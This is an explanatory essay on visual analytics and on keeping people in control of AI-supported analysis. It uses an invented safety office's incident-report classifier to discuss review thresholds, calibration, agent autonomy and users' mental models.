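# Visual analytics for keeping people in control of AI-supported analysis and decisions

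## What visual analytics is and why it involves people

Visual analytics combines automated data analysis with interactive displays to support a person's reasoning and decisions. A program counts, groups or predicts, and a display shows the results to someone who can question them, change the settings and run the analysis again. Applications include climate research, fraud detection, network security and emergency response. The field got its name in the mid-2000s, and two research programmes, one American and one European, shaped it.

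The American programme was a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security chartered a National Visualization and Analytics Center, and a panel of researchers and government experts had nine months to write its research agenda. The agenda, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, came out in 2005 and defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". The panel complained that agencies could collect immigration records, travel patterns and telephone calls faster than anyone could analyse them, and that the few relevant items might be incomplete, contradictory or deliberately misleading. Besides more computing, the panel wanted software that would produce "high-quality human judgment with a limited investment of the analysts' time". These two goals conflict, so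 a designer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

The field grew quickly. In May 2008 James Thomas, who had signed the agenda's preface with Kristin Cook, put the number of researchers at over 1,000, up from 40 a few years earlier (HPCwire, *The New Science of Visual Analytics*, 2008). This is an estimate by someone who was promoting the field.

In Europe the concern was information overload in general, and the definition became narrower. *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008) required automated analysis techniques to be combined with interactive visualisations to support understanding, reasoning and decision-making based on very large and complex datasets. An interactive map with no algorithm behind it could therefore count as visual analytics under the American definition but not the European one. In the European approach, a designer first finds the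 best algorithm for the task, then works out where it stops being adequate, and builds the display and controls to address those limits.

An EU-funded project then produced a book-length research plan, *Mastering the Information Age*. In it, Keim, Kohlhammer and colleagues (2010) kept the 2008 definition and traced the field to the statistician John Tukey, whose 1977 book urged analysts to use charts to explore data and not only to present finished results. They also pointed to CoCo, a chip-design system of the early 1990s that was already doing visual analytics a decade before the field had that name. CoCo's numerical optimisation algorithms had serious weaknesses when they ran alone, but an experienced chip designer who watched and guided them could make up for some of these.

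### A safety office and its classifier

In an invented example, a safety office has 10,000 short incident reports from staff at several depots and wants to find the ones that describe an equipment failure. One officer would need 500 hours to read them all at three minutes each, so the office runs a classifier. It gives each report a probability of describing an equipment failure, such as 0.97 for a snapped lifting chain, 0.04 for a wasp sting, and 0.52 for a note that a gate "stuck again, so we forced it".

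This report often uses five terms from machine learning. A *model* is a set of calculations that a program has fitted to examples and can apply to new data. A *classifier* is a model that sorts items into categories, often with a probability attached. A *feature* is a property of an item that enters the calculation, such as how often the word "brake" occurs in a report. A *parameter* is a number that controls the calculation, such as the weight given to "brake". *Training data* are the examples to which the program fits the model. Here, they are 800 old reports (again an invented number) that officers had already marked as equipment failures or not.

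Fitting sets most of a classifier's parameters, but most methods also require a person to choose some settings, such as how many groups a program should look for. Keim and colleagues noted in 2008 that this choice is usually not trivial and often needs an expert. So even an analysis that looks fully automatic tends to depend on a person's decisions.

### How the loop works

The 2010 book shows visual analytics as four ovals joined by arrows: data, models, visualisation and knowledge. After cleaning the data, an analyst can build a model first and then inspect it on a display, or look at the data first and then use automated analysis to check what they seemed to see. An arrow runs back from knowledge to data because what the analyst has learned changes the next round of analysis. The diagram describes the computer's part clearly but shows little of what the person does.

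Dominik Sacha and his co-workers at the University of Konstanz tried to fill in that half in 2014. Their knowledge generation model, which Sacha (2018), in *Knowledge Generation in Visual Analytics*, set out again at length, keeps data, model and visualisation on the computer's side and puts three loops on the person's side, each inside a larger one. (The word "model" is doing double duty here. The knowledge generation model describes a process that includes people, while a classifier is an artefact inside that process. A user's *mental model* is something else again, the working idea of how a system behaves that the user relies on to predict it.)

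The innermost loop is exploration. The analyst takes an *action*, such as selecting data, fitting a model or changing what a chart displays, and looks for a *finding*, which is any observation that interests them. Suppose an officer charts how many reports from each depot have a probability above 0.5 each month. The harbour depot usually has about 40, but in March it has two. The absence of an expected pattern, as in this case, is also a finding.

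A finding has no meaning outside the chart until the analyst interprets it in terms of the problem, which turns it into an *insight*. This interpretation is part of the second loop, verification. The officer knows that the harbour depot switched in March to a new reporting form with tick-boxes and very little free text. Perhaps the equipment is failing as often as before, but the reports no longer contain enough text for the classifier to recognise the failures. This is a *hypothesis*, an assumption about the world that the officer can test. If it is right, some of the March reports with low probabilities should describe equipment failures, whereas they should not if the depot had fewer failures that month. The officer reads 50 of these reports and finds 18 failures.

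In Sacha's account, a sequence like this involves three kinds of reasoning. The officer thinks of a possible explanation for a surprising observation (abduction), works out what the data should contain if the explanation is right (deduction), and judges the explanation by the reports they have read (induction).

The outermost loop produces *knowledge*, which in this scheme means justified belief. The officer decides whether to accept the evidence or check it further, against other data or with a colleague at the depot. The decision depends partly on how the evidence was produced, since an analyst may trust a statistical test more than a pattern in a picture. Once the officer accepts the explanation, the 50 reports, now labelled, can be added to the training data so that the next version of the classifier can learn from examples of the new form.

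In real work, analysts pursue several hypotheses at once and jump between the loops, which Sacha allows for. The scheme is a description, not a tested theory. Its designers assembled it from earlier accounts of reasoning and data mining, then compared existing systems against it. This shows that the vocabulary fits, but not that a system designed along these lines will lead to better decisions. For someone judging a system, the scheme's most useful part is probably the distinction between finding and insight, because a display can reveal many striking patterns and still leave its user with no idea what they mean for the depots.

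Later versions of the loop give the computer a more active part. *Human-Computer Collaboration for Visual Analytics* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes human and artificial agents that both observe and act on a shared environment of data, displays and settings. It uses "artificial agent" broadly, to include even an algorithm that tracks which houses a buyer bookmarks and highlights similar ones on a map. "AI agent" usually refers more narrowly to an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools to reach a goal.

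### Reasons for involving a person

One reason to keep the officer is that people often start an analysis without knowing quite what they are asking. Keim and colleagues held that fully automated search, filtering and analysis work reliably only for problems that are well defined and well understood. *The human is the loop* (Endert, Hossain and colleagues, 2014) describes a problem that was not well defined at the start. A researcher studying bat sonar was dividing the surface of a horseshoe bat's ear into regions, using a program that groups similar points. With two groups, the ridges and the border of the ear fell into the same group, so he asked for three, hoping to separate them. The new result divided the border into layers but lost the ridges. He decided that the ridges mattered more, merged the border layers and got the ridges back. Then he split the border again and finished with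 four groups. He could not have specified that result in advance, because he worked out what he wanted by seeing results that were wrong for him. This is one expert using a tool in its designers' own paper, so it illustrates the point but does not show how common such cases are. The safety office will have the same problem as soon as somebody has to decide whether a gate that staff habitually force open counts as an equipment failure. The probability of 0.52 cannot settle that, because the office has not finished defining the category.

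Another reason to involve people is that they may know relevant things about the problem that are not in the data given to the machine. This is called *soft knowledge*, and the officer's memory of the new form is an example. *Why Visualize?* (Streeb, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) sorts the ingredients of a decision into measurements, formal theory and a mental component that is neither measured nor formalised. Its example is buying a house. A buyer's limit of "about a million dollars" becomes exactly a million in a database filter, which then excludes a slightly more expensive house whose owner would have lowered the price. Some soft knowledge can be turned into data, and the office should record form changes in a database and feed them to the classifier. But somebody first has to realise that form changes matter, and in the example the officer realised this only on seeing the March figures.

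The remaining reason to involve people is that someone must answer for the decision. Suppose a hoist fails and injures a worker, and a report of the same fault had been lying in the pile with a probability of 0.08. The worker's family will want to know why nobody read it. Keim and colleagues stressed that when a decision turns out wrong, it must be possible to examine the procedure behind it. Streeb and colleagues add that contracts or the law may require an audit, which complex machine-learning models make harder. Strictly, these are arguments for good records and intelligible models, and a fully automatic system could have both. But the system cannot be obliged to explain the missed report or put things right. That duty falls on a person or an organisation whether or not anyone looked at the screen, so it is unwise to give the responsible person no way to check the analysis.

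There is also a serious case against involving people. They are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. Streeb and colleagues, who favour human involvement, concede that automated machine learning appeals partly because it avoids the costs of involving people. Sacha notes that people can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once and that too much information and too many options often overwhelm analysts. In the safety office, requiring an officer to confirm every label would bring back the 500 hours that the classifier was supposed to save, and a dangerous hoist might stay in service for weeks in the meantime. Review also does not guarantee a better list. An officer who corrects 60 wrong labels but overturns 100 right ones leaves the list with 40 more errors than it started with. Visual analytics researchers have been slow to answer these objections with measurements.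 Zhang (2025), in *Complex Cognition*, reviewed 230 papers on such systems from 2007 to 2021 and found that fewer than 7% evaluated their system by experiment.

Unclear questions and missing knowledge are reasons to involve a person because a person can be expected to improve the answer. These reasons apply to some tasks and not others, and they weaken as automated methods improve and organisations write down more of their knowledge. Answerability does not depend on accuracy in the same way, because an office with a near-perfect classifier would still have to answer for the reports it misclassified. But answerability requires someone with the authority and the means to inspect and change what the system does, so having an officer click "confirm" 10,000 times is not enough.

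### "The human is the loop"

Much writing on the subject describes people's role with the phrase "human in the loop". In its broad sense, this covers any arrangement in which a person's input can change what an automated process does or what follows from its output. In 2014, Endert and colleagues objected to a narrower meaning they thought the phrase implied, in which algorithms "occasionally consult human experts for feedback and course correction". Under that arrangement, the algorithm's requirements determine when the person acts and on what. Results appear out of context, so the analyst cannot tell what they mean or why they matter. The controls are the algorithm's own settings, which make little sense to anyone who does not know its mathematics. An analyst who already had too much data must then manage too many algorithms, each with different settings.

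Endert and colleagues proposed instead that "the human is the loop", meaning that designers should start with the analyst's existing process and fit the algorithms into it. Analysts search for relevant material, form hypotheses, look for evidence for and against them, and go back for more. In the proposed approach, a computation starts from something the analyst is already doing, and its result appears where the analyst is already looking. In one of their prototypes, an analyst arranges documents on a large screen and can ask for a chain of documents that connects two of them. The chain appears in the space between the two, and the analyst can extend it by hand. Another prototype treats moving two documents together as a hint about what makes them similar, a technique known as semantic interaction.

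This argument is strongest for the kind of work Endert and colleagues had in mind. One of their test collections holds 4,474 documents, mostly synthetic news stories, of which about thirteen bear on a hidden threat. An analyst who finds all thirteen still has to work out what the threat is. They go further and suggest that an analyst given the conclusion at the start would probably not recognise it as meaningful, because the understanding comes from the search. This is plausible for an investigation like that one but much too strong as a general rule. A maintenance crew can use a correct list of broken hoists at once, without having taken part in the analysis.

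Endert and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal also has a drawback. If a system infers its settings from what analysts do naturally, the analysts may not know what it has inferred. Explicit controls are clumsier, but they let a person state exactly what should change. Endert and colleagues describe the task as staying as close as possible to the analyst's own process while preserving control.

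The safety office has both kinds of work. The classifier should sort 10,000 reports into a category that everyone understands, with an officer checking where a check is worth the time. Finding out why the harbour depot's figures collapsed in March is an investigation, so the officer's questions should determine what is computed. An officer using only a screen built for sorting, with a probability and two buttons beside each report, would have had no way to notice the collapse.

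## Choosing which decisions a person should make

A safety office that uses software to sort 10,000 incident reports has more to decide than how to classify each report. Before the sorting, someone has to define "equipment failure", choose old reports to train on and pick a type of model. Afterward, someone has to decide whether to take a hoist out of service. The best division of work between the safety officer and the software can differ from one decision to the next, so a designer should begin by listing the decisions.

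*Visual Analytics and Human Involvement in Machine Learning* (Eisler and Meyer, 2020) divides machine learning into seven steps: collecting data, preparing it, selecting a model, training it, evaluating and interpreting the results, tuning the settings and making predictions. At the time, people took part in practically all of these steps. AI agents can now carry out several of them, but the list is still useful for finding decisions that nobody noticed making, such as dropping every report without a date.

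For each decision, the designer then asks four questions:

1. What does the person know about it that the machine does not?
2. What does an error cost?
3. Can somebody undo the decision, and until when?
4. How much attention does a review take, and how often?

If the person knows nothing extra and is no more accurate than the machine, a review takes time and improves nothing. *Human-Guided Visual Analytics for Big Data* (Karimzadeh, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of what people may know. They can often tell whether an extreme value is a mistake or a real event, and they may notice that conditions have changed since a model was trained. They can also recognise sarcasm, as in "The whole house is flooded. How great!" Current language models are much less likely to misread that sentence than the programs of 2020, so an assessment of what the person adds can go out of date. That assessment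 also changes once the office has recorded the officer's knowledge as data.

A person should review a decision only if an error would be serious enough to justify the attention the review takes. They can check reversible decisions afterwards, perhaps only a sample of them, but have to check irreversible ones before they take effect.

Eisler and Meyer point out that algorithms can use data to find the model that does best on a given criterion, but only people can decide what the criterion should be. In the safety office, this means deciding how many wasted readings to accept to avoid one missed failure. Spending an hour on that decision affects all 10,000 reports, while a person can read only 20 in the same time.

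For the invented office, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | What the officer knows | Cost of an error | Undoing it | Attention needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an equipment failure | What the list is for | Affects every label | Possible, with relabelling | A few hours, once | Officer |
| The model's settings | Very little | Usually visible in tests | Easy | High if done by hand | Software |
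| Whether a report describes a failure | Sometimes a lot | Varies with the equipment | Possible until somebody gets hurt | Three minutes, up to 10,000 times | Classifier, with the officer reading some |
| Taking a hoist out of service | What work the depot has planned | High either way | Possible, but the work is lost | A few cases a week | Officer |
| Deleting old reports | Which cases may end in court | High | Impossible | A few minutes a year | Officer, beforehand |

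### When a report is worth reading

The third row does not specify which reports the officer should read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missed failure costs the office 50, reading a report costs 1, and the officer recognises 90% of the failures they read. The office treats unread reports as harmless, so it misses every failure among them. The calculation also assumes that the officer never mistakes a harmless report for a failure.

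Let *p* be the probability that a report describes a failure. Leaving the report unread has an expected loss of 50*p*. Reading it has a fixed loss of 1, plus a loss of 50 if the officer overlooks a failure. The officer overlooks one failure in ten, so the expected loss from reading is 1 + 5*p*. This is less than 50*p* when *p* is above 1/45, or about 0.022, so the officer should read every report above that probability.

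This is far below the 0.5 that many people would choose without calculating. Even the wasp sting, at 0.04, is worth reading, with an average saving of 0.8. The threshold is the cost of reading divided by the product of the reader's recognition rate and the cost of a miss. If a missed hoist failure costs 5,000 (also invented), the threshold drops to about 0.0002, and the officer should read almost everything that mentions a hoist. A single threshold for hoists and gates would therefore work poorly. Eisler and Meyer describe a more general tool, the profit curve, which accounts for the costs and benefits of correct and incorrect classifications when an office ranks its cases and acts on those at the top.

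Which reports the officer should read also depends on what the office can do without reading them. Suppose it can send a mechanic at once, and a wasted trip costs 5 (another invented figure). A trip to a real failure is necessary anyway, so acting on an unread report costs an extra 5(1 − *p*) on average. This is less than the cost of reading when *p* is above 0.4, so the officer would read only the reports with *p* between 0.022 and 0.4. The office would send a mechanic to the gate at 0.52 without reading the report, even though the classifier is less certain about it than about any other report mentioned so far. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a person can therefore pick the wrong cases, because it ignores the costs.

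### When the probabilities are wrong

All of this relies on the classifier being well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Of the reports it puts at 0.01, about 1% should describe failures. Suppose there are 4,000 such reports (an invented number). If the classifier is well calibrated, 40 of them describe failures. Leaving them all unread costs 2,000 and reading them would cost 4,200, so the office is right to leave them. But if 5% describe failures, there are 200 failures, and leaving the reports unread costs 10,000, against 5,000 for reading them. The office then loses 5,000 by following its rule, and it can't tell from the screen, which looks the same in both cases.

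Overestimates waste the officer's time. If the classifier estimates a rate of 0.04 for a group of reports whose true rate is 0.01, the officer spends 1.05 per report to avoid a loss of 0.50.

The harbour depot's March reports are an extreme case. Of the 50 low-probability reports that the officer read, 36% described failures, about 16 times the threshold. The rule could have left these reports unread. Calibration across the whole pile might still have looked good, because one depot contributes few reports in one month. A classifier can also rank reports well but be badly calibrated, in which case the office would know which reports to read first but not where to stop.

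The remedy is to read a random sample of the reports below the threshold, separately for each depot. The sample has to be fairly large because failures are rare among these reports. A sample of 200 contains two failures on average if the true rate is 1%, and ten if it is 5%. Even at 5%, a sample of 20 would contain no failures more than a third of the time. Reading 200 reports costs 200, far less than the 5,000 that could be lost.

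### Two experiments with decision trees

The threshold calculation assumes that the officer can recognise failures that the classifier misses. Tam, Kothari and Chen looked for evidence of this advantage in *An Analysis of Machine- and Human-Analytics in Classification* (2017). They compared decision trees built by people using visual analytics with trees that algorithms built from the same features. A decision tree classifies an item through a series of tests, such as whether the mouth widens by more than a certain amount. The algorithms were C4.5 and CART, two long-established methods that choose each test by a single statistical measure.

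The first case used 68 videos of faces showing anger, surprise, sadness or a smile. Software reduced each video to 322 features by summarising 14 facial measurements in 23 ways. A researcher built a decision tree by examining the features in a parallel coordinates plot, which has one vertical axis for each feature and one line for each video. Tam and colleagues state that this tree was better than the one produced by the C4.5 algorithm, but they give no accuracy figures for this case.

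The second case used 196 images from the internet, 49 each of bubble charts, treemaps, parallel coordinates plots and bar graphs, with 222 features per image. One researcher built three trees from different training sets. The table shows how often each tree correctly identified the chart type in images held back for testing.

| Training set | Person with visual analytics | C4.5 | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
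| 70% of the images | 70.00% | 68.33% | 68.33% |
| 30% of the images | 69.12% | 62.50% | 66.18% |
| 70% of the images, minus most of the bubble charts | 71.67% | 61.67% | 51.67% |

The person did better than both algorithms in every row, with the largest lead where the training data are skewed. But the test sets were small. Based on the percentages, they appear to be 60 images in the first and third rows and 136 in the second. The person's lead is therefore one image in the first row, four over CART and nine over C4.5 in the second, and six over C4.5 and twelve over CART in the third. On another measure, of how well a classifier ranks items, CART was slightly ahead in the first two rows.

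The researcher had C4.5's statistics on screen and used them to decide which of the 222 axes to look at first, typically inspecting between 5 and 20 before choosing one. The study is therefore better evidence for visual analytics than for unaided human judgement.

Tam and colleagues credit the difference to the soft knowledge of the two tree-builders, who preferred features on which several statistics agreed, looked ahead to later steps, avoided axes with outliers and put each cut-off midway between two groups. They also used what they knew about the subject, for example that a smile changes the width of the mouth. Only some of this is really soft knowledge. A programmer could tell an algorithm to put its cut-offs midway or to look several steps ahead, but the algorithm received only the features and the labels, so it could not use knowledge of how people smile or check a video to see whether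 an odd value was a mistake.

Tam and colleagues also estimate the amount of soft knowledge in bits. A bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. With 7.4 billion people, four expressions and five variations of each, there are 148 billion possible videos, and identifying one takes 37.1 bits. The 68 videos are a tiny fraction of these, which the researchers convert into 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ bits of known information. They assume that the algorithm retains half of that. They count a person as knowing a fifth of all possible videos, or 7.4 bits, because a person can imagine at least one variation of each expression on any face. By this estimate, the person has 871 million times as much information as the algorithm.

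That number deserves very little weight. It rests on the assumption that imagining a stranger's smile is equivalent to having seen it, and it leaves out the labels on the 68 videos, which the paper puts at up to 136 bits and which both sides had. Another estimate is that choosing two cut-offs on an axis with 101 positions supplies 13.3 bits, but this figure measures only the number of options, so choosing at random would supply just as many. Tam and colleagues themselves warn that having soft knowledge available is not the same as using it.

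Only one person built the trees in each case, so the benefit of the method cannot be separated from that person's skill. In the second case, the same researcher built all three trees, so experience with one could have helped with the next. The result is a reason to expect that people help most when training data are scarce or unbalanced, as in an office with 800 labelled reports and a new form. It is weak evidence of how much they help, and it does not show how they would compare with current models. How people put knowledge into models has since become a research subject in its own right, and a survey of it appeared in 2026.

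### Chen and Golan's cost-benefit ratio

The bits come from a more general theory. Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, proposed a measure that applies to any step in an analysis, whether a person or a computer carries it out:

(uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it − distortion) ÷ cost

They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over all possible values and *p* is the probability of each. In an invented example, a report can be one of eight equally likely kinds, four of them failures and four harmless, so its entropy is 3 bits. A display that shows only "failure" or "harmless" has an entropy of 1 bit. Chen later called this 2-bit difference *alphabet compression*, where an "alphabet" is the set of possible values.

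A good process discards information that the decision does not need. In Chen and Golan's example, a trader watches share prices and chooses whether to buy, sell or hold. One hour of prices at five-second intervals can take up to 23,040 bits, but the choice takes fewer than 2, so almost all the information has to be discarded before the decision.

The *distortion* term is a penalty for misleading the user. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the original data with what the user would infer about them from the display. If an officer sees "failure" and correctly considers all four kinds of failure equally likely, the distortion is zero and the benefit is 2 bits. If the officer assumes that every failure is a stuck gate, the distortion is 1 bit, which halves the benefit. Soft knowledge enters the formula through this term, so the same display can benefit one user more than another.

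*Cost* is in principle energy, though in practice it is measured in time or money. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (Chen and Sbert, 2021) also includes mental effort and the consequences of errors. If the officer needs two seconds to take in the label, the ratio is 1 bit per second with the right picture and 0.5 with the wrong one.

This measure is helpful for thinking about a design because it makes the designer ask what each step discards, who can fill in the gaps and at what cost. But it has serious problems as a number to optimise. Taken literally, a blank screen scores better than the label, because it removes all 3 bits and causes no distortion for an officer who knows that the eight kinds are equally common. Chen and Golan partly avoid this by letting the final decision define the task, so the comparison only makes sense between processes that end in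 the same choice. Bits also don't measure importance. Confusing a broken hoist with a wasp sting counts for no more than confusing two harmless reports, unless the designer includes the consequences in the cost.

Chen and Sbert identified another fault: the distortion has no upper limit. They imagine doctors and patients looking at a medical image in which a curved artery appears flat. Whether the artery is curved or flat involves at most 1 bit of uncertainty, yet believing the image produces a distortion of 6.50 bits. The distortion is 1.12 bits for patients, who partly recognise the error, and zero for doctors, so by this measure the doctors' knowledge is worth 6.50 bits and the patients' 5.38. The probabilities behind these figures are invented. Chen and Sbert proposed replacing the distortion term with one that has a limit, and compared several candidates. The threshold calculation is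 more useful to the safety office because it uses costs that the office can debate.

### What a system may do, and what it may do without approval

Being able to undo a decision matters more when the software can act. An AI agent in the safety office might read a report, look up the hoist's service history, book a mechanic and close the file. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate two things that the designer of such a system has to settle: its *agency* (what it can see and change) and its *autonomy* (how much it does without human involvement).

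They divide agency and autonomy into five levels each. At the lowest level of agency, the system only works on text that somebody supplies. The higher levels add safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then the ability to make changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts, and finally changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person commands each sub-task. At the second, the person and the system work back and forth. At the third, the system leads the planning but stops to confirm its direction. At the fourth, it works alone but waits for approval before consequential actions. At the fifth, it runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.

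An agent that can delete files but asks before each deletion has high agency and low autonomy. An agent that scans reports all night but can only post a summary has low agency and high autonomy. The distinction matters because approval does not make an action reversible. If an officer approves deleting the wrong file, the file is still gone. The office could guard against hasty approvals by reducing the agent's agency. It could send deleted files to a holding folder for 30 days, or build limits into the deletion tool so that it refuses forbidden requests whatever the model outputs.

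Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to limit a system's autonomy: *checkpoints*, where the system always stops for a person, and *escalation*, where it stops only if it determines that it should not continue. In one of their examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email them to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped this checkpoint as the classifier improved. Now a document goes to an expert only if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Safin and Balta report neither the threshold nor the error rate, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it worked. They also class the emails as reversible because a recipient can send back a misdirected document, but this is doubtful if the recipient has already read personal data in it.

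Escalation has the same weakness as the threshold rule. In March the classifier gave the harbour reports low probabilities of failure with no indication of uncertainty, so an agent relying on those numbers would not have stopped to ask. The office could use escalation for booking inspections, where a mistake means a wasted trip, and keep a checkpoint for returning a hoist to service.

### Changing the division as models improve

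A better classifier gives the officer less to read under the same rule, because it scores more of the harmless reports close to zero and fewer above 0.022. Safin and Balta argue that a stronger model can also be given more autonomy, so that work that needed approval with a weak model may run under observation once errors are rare enough. This holds if each error causes the same loss as before. But an office that buys a stronger model will probably also give it more to do. If errors become ten times rarer and each causes ten times the loss, the expected loss is unchanged.

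An index published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests how quickly the division of work between people and AI can change. It measures AI's share in the company's own research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, one below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

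Anthropic used its own product, Claude, to measure how automated its work was. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude investigated how staff had done them and rated the level of automation. METR, an independent research organisation, later reviewed the company's internal data. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one of METR's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The index is probably right about the direction of change, but a company that builds AI models is a poor guide to its pace in a safety office.

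Anthropic's experience with limited human attention is more transferable. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company has since had to ration human attention when monitoring its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that automated checks flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work a week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

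The safety office should therefore revisit the four questions whenever it changes the model, the reporting form or the agent's powers. It should also keep reading its random samples when all seems well, because the officer has fewer chances to notice a change when the model is better. If the officer's corrections are wrong as often as they are right, the officer should stop correcting that kind of label and spend the time on defining a failure or on the hoists.

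## Working out what the user must understand

After settling which decisions belong to the safety officer, the designer must work out what the officer needs to know to make them well. Nobody needs to understand the whole system, but a user may need to know five things: where the data came from and what is missing, what the software did to the data before displaying them, how the model behaves and where it fails, how uncertain the result is, and what the user's own input will change.

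### Five kinds of understanding

The invented safety office has data only on the incidents that staff chose to report. If the night shift at one depot rarely files reports, that depot will look safe on every chart, and a better classifier would not change that. An officer deciding where to send inspectors has to know about this gap. The officer should also know which depots and years the 800 training reports came from, because the classifier's performance on other kinds of report is uncertain until someone tests it.

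Software usually changes data before displaying them. Suppose the office's program merges all reports about the same machine on the same day, so that complaints from four workers about one hoist appear as a single line. The officer deciding whether to take the hoist out of service needs to know this, since four independent complaints are stronger evidence than one. Counting only reports above a threshold can also hide failures. The chart that showed the harbour depot falling from about 40 reports to two includes only reports with a probability above 0.5. If the classifier is well calibrated, a hundred reports at 0.04 contain four failures on average, but none of those reports appear in the chart.

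To decide which reports to read, an officer needs to know how the model behaves and which kinds of report it gets wrong. A single figure for overall accuracy is little help, because it doesn't show where the model fails. An officer who knows that the classifier uses the free text and ignores the tick-boxes, for example, will suspend the 0.022 threshold for the harbour depot and read a sample instead.

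The officer needs to know how uncertain a total is before acting on it. The officer read 50 low-probability harbour reports and found 18 failures. If those 50 were a random sample of 120 such reports (another invented number), the best estimate is 43 failures among the 120, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31 to 55. The depot's usual 40 lies inside that range, so the office has no reason to think the harbour has become safer and should not move its mechanic elsewhere. But the range is too wide to show whether failures have risen by a quarter, so the officer would have to read the other 70 reports before asking for a second mechanic.

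The effect of the user's own input is the easiest of the five to overlook. Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, argue that people who take an active part in building a model need to understand how the machine uses what they give it. This is harder than it sounds, even with a simple method. Suppose the office uses a *naive Bayes* classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with the odds of a failure in the training data and multiplies them by a ratio for each word, which is the word's frequency in failures divided by its frequency in harmless reports:

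odds of a failure = (failures ÷ harmless reports) × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

In an invented example, the training data contain 200 failures and 600 harmless reports, so the starting odds of failure are 1/3. The word "stuck" multiplies the odds by 2.6, "forced" multiplies them by 1.25, and the other words leave them unchanged. The report that the gate "stuck again, so we forced it" then has odds of failure of 1/3 × 2.6 × 1.25 = 1.083, which is a probability of 0.52.

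The officer now marks this report as a failure, and the program updates the model. Few earlier failures contained "forced", so one more raises its ratio noticeably, to about 1.5. "Stuck" is more common and rises only to 2.7. The gate's probability rises to 0.58. Other reports that use these words rise too, so a report about a filing cabinet that somebody forced open goes from 0.29 to 0.33. An officer might reasonably not expect the click to affect other reports, or might expect it to put all forced gates on the list from then on, which it does not do. If the office wants every forced gate on the list, the officer should change the definition of a failure and relabel the old reports to match.

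### Knowing the algorithm and predicting its behaviour

An officer could follow that calculation and still be unable to predict how the classifier will score the next report, because the score depends on thousands of word ratios. Another officer who has never seen the calculation but has worked with the scores for a year may predict them quite well. For most of the office's decisions, being able to predict the scores is more useful than understanding the calculation.

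Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish *functional* mental models, which cover how to use a system, from *structural* ones, which cover how and why it works. A functional model built from experience, however, is reliable only while conditions stay the same. An officer who has watched scores for a year cannot tell from that experience how a new tick-box form will affect them, whereas anyone who knows that the classifier uses only free text can predict the problem before the first form arrives. The officer therefore needs to understand a small part of the structure, above all what information the model receives and what it ignores, but not most of the mathematics.

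A person can also read a model without understanding it. Andrienko and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work, a rule that puts an item in class 1 if one feature is above 5, another is below 7 and a third is above 10. An expert may know what the three features mean and see that the rule is accurate without knowing why it should work. In the safety office, such a rule might classify any report of fewer than twelve words as harmless. The officer can follow this rule but should still be suspicious of it, because a short report is no evidence that a hoist is safe.

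A model can also be too large to understand. A person can trace any branch of a decision tree with hundreds of nodes but cannot grasp the whole tree. The Lamarr Institute's *Towards human-centred Machine Learning* describes one remedy from the same research group, in which a program combines similar rules into fewer, more general ones that users can open to see the originals. The simplified description need not predict as well as the real model. Researchers can test whether this is acceptable by studying how people react to explanations that are not quite true.

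### What explanations did for users in three experiments

Todd Kulesza and his colleagues ran three experiments on this subject between 2012 and 2015, with music recommenders and a message sorter. These systems are old and simple by current standards, but the experiments measured what people understood as well as whether they liked the explanations.

The 2012 experiment tested whether ordinary users could learn how a recommender works. Its 62 participants, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science, used an internet radio program called AuPair. They started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs or setting it to prefer or avoid music of a certain description. All received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen 30 received another 15 minutes of instruction on how the program determined which artists were similar and where its descriptions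 of music came from. Everyone then used AuPair as they pleased until the fifth day.

The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions, each of which described a goal and offered four actions that might achieve it. They weighted each answer by the participant's confidence, so scores could run from −24, for someone who was sure and wrong every time, to +24. The group with the extra explanation scored significantly higher on the first day and again on the fifth, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. However, the other group's confidence in its own account of the program rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, catching up with that of the better-informed group. Five days of use had made these people more confident but not measurably more accurate, which should worry a safety office that expects its officers to learn on the job how the classifier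 behaves.

The benefits of understanding were less clear. Neither the extra explanation nor the accuracy of a person's mental model predicted satisfaction with the music. People whose mental models improved during the five days were more likely to think their effort had been worthwhile, but the improvement explained only about 7% of the variation. In the group with the extra explanation, those who improved more had also made more adjustments, but it is unclear which caused the other. There is also no correct playlist to check the results against. The experiment gives good evidence that 15 minutes of teaching can work, but it does little to show that the teaching leads to better recommendations.

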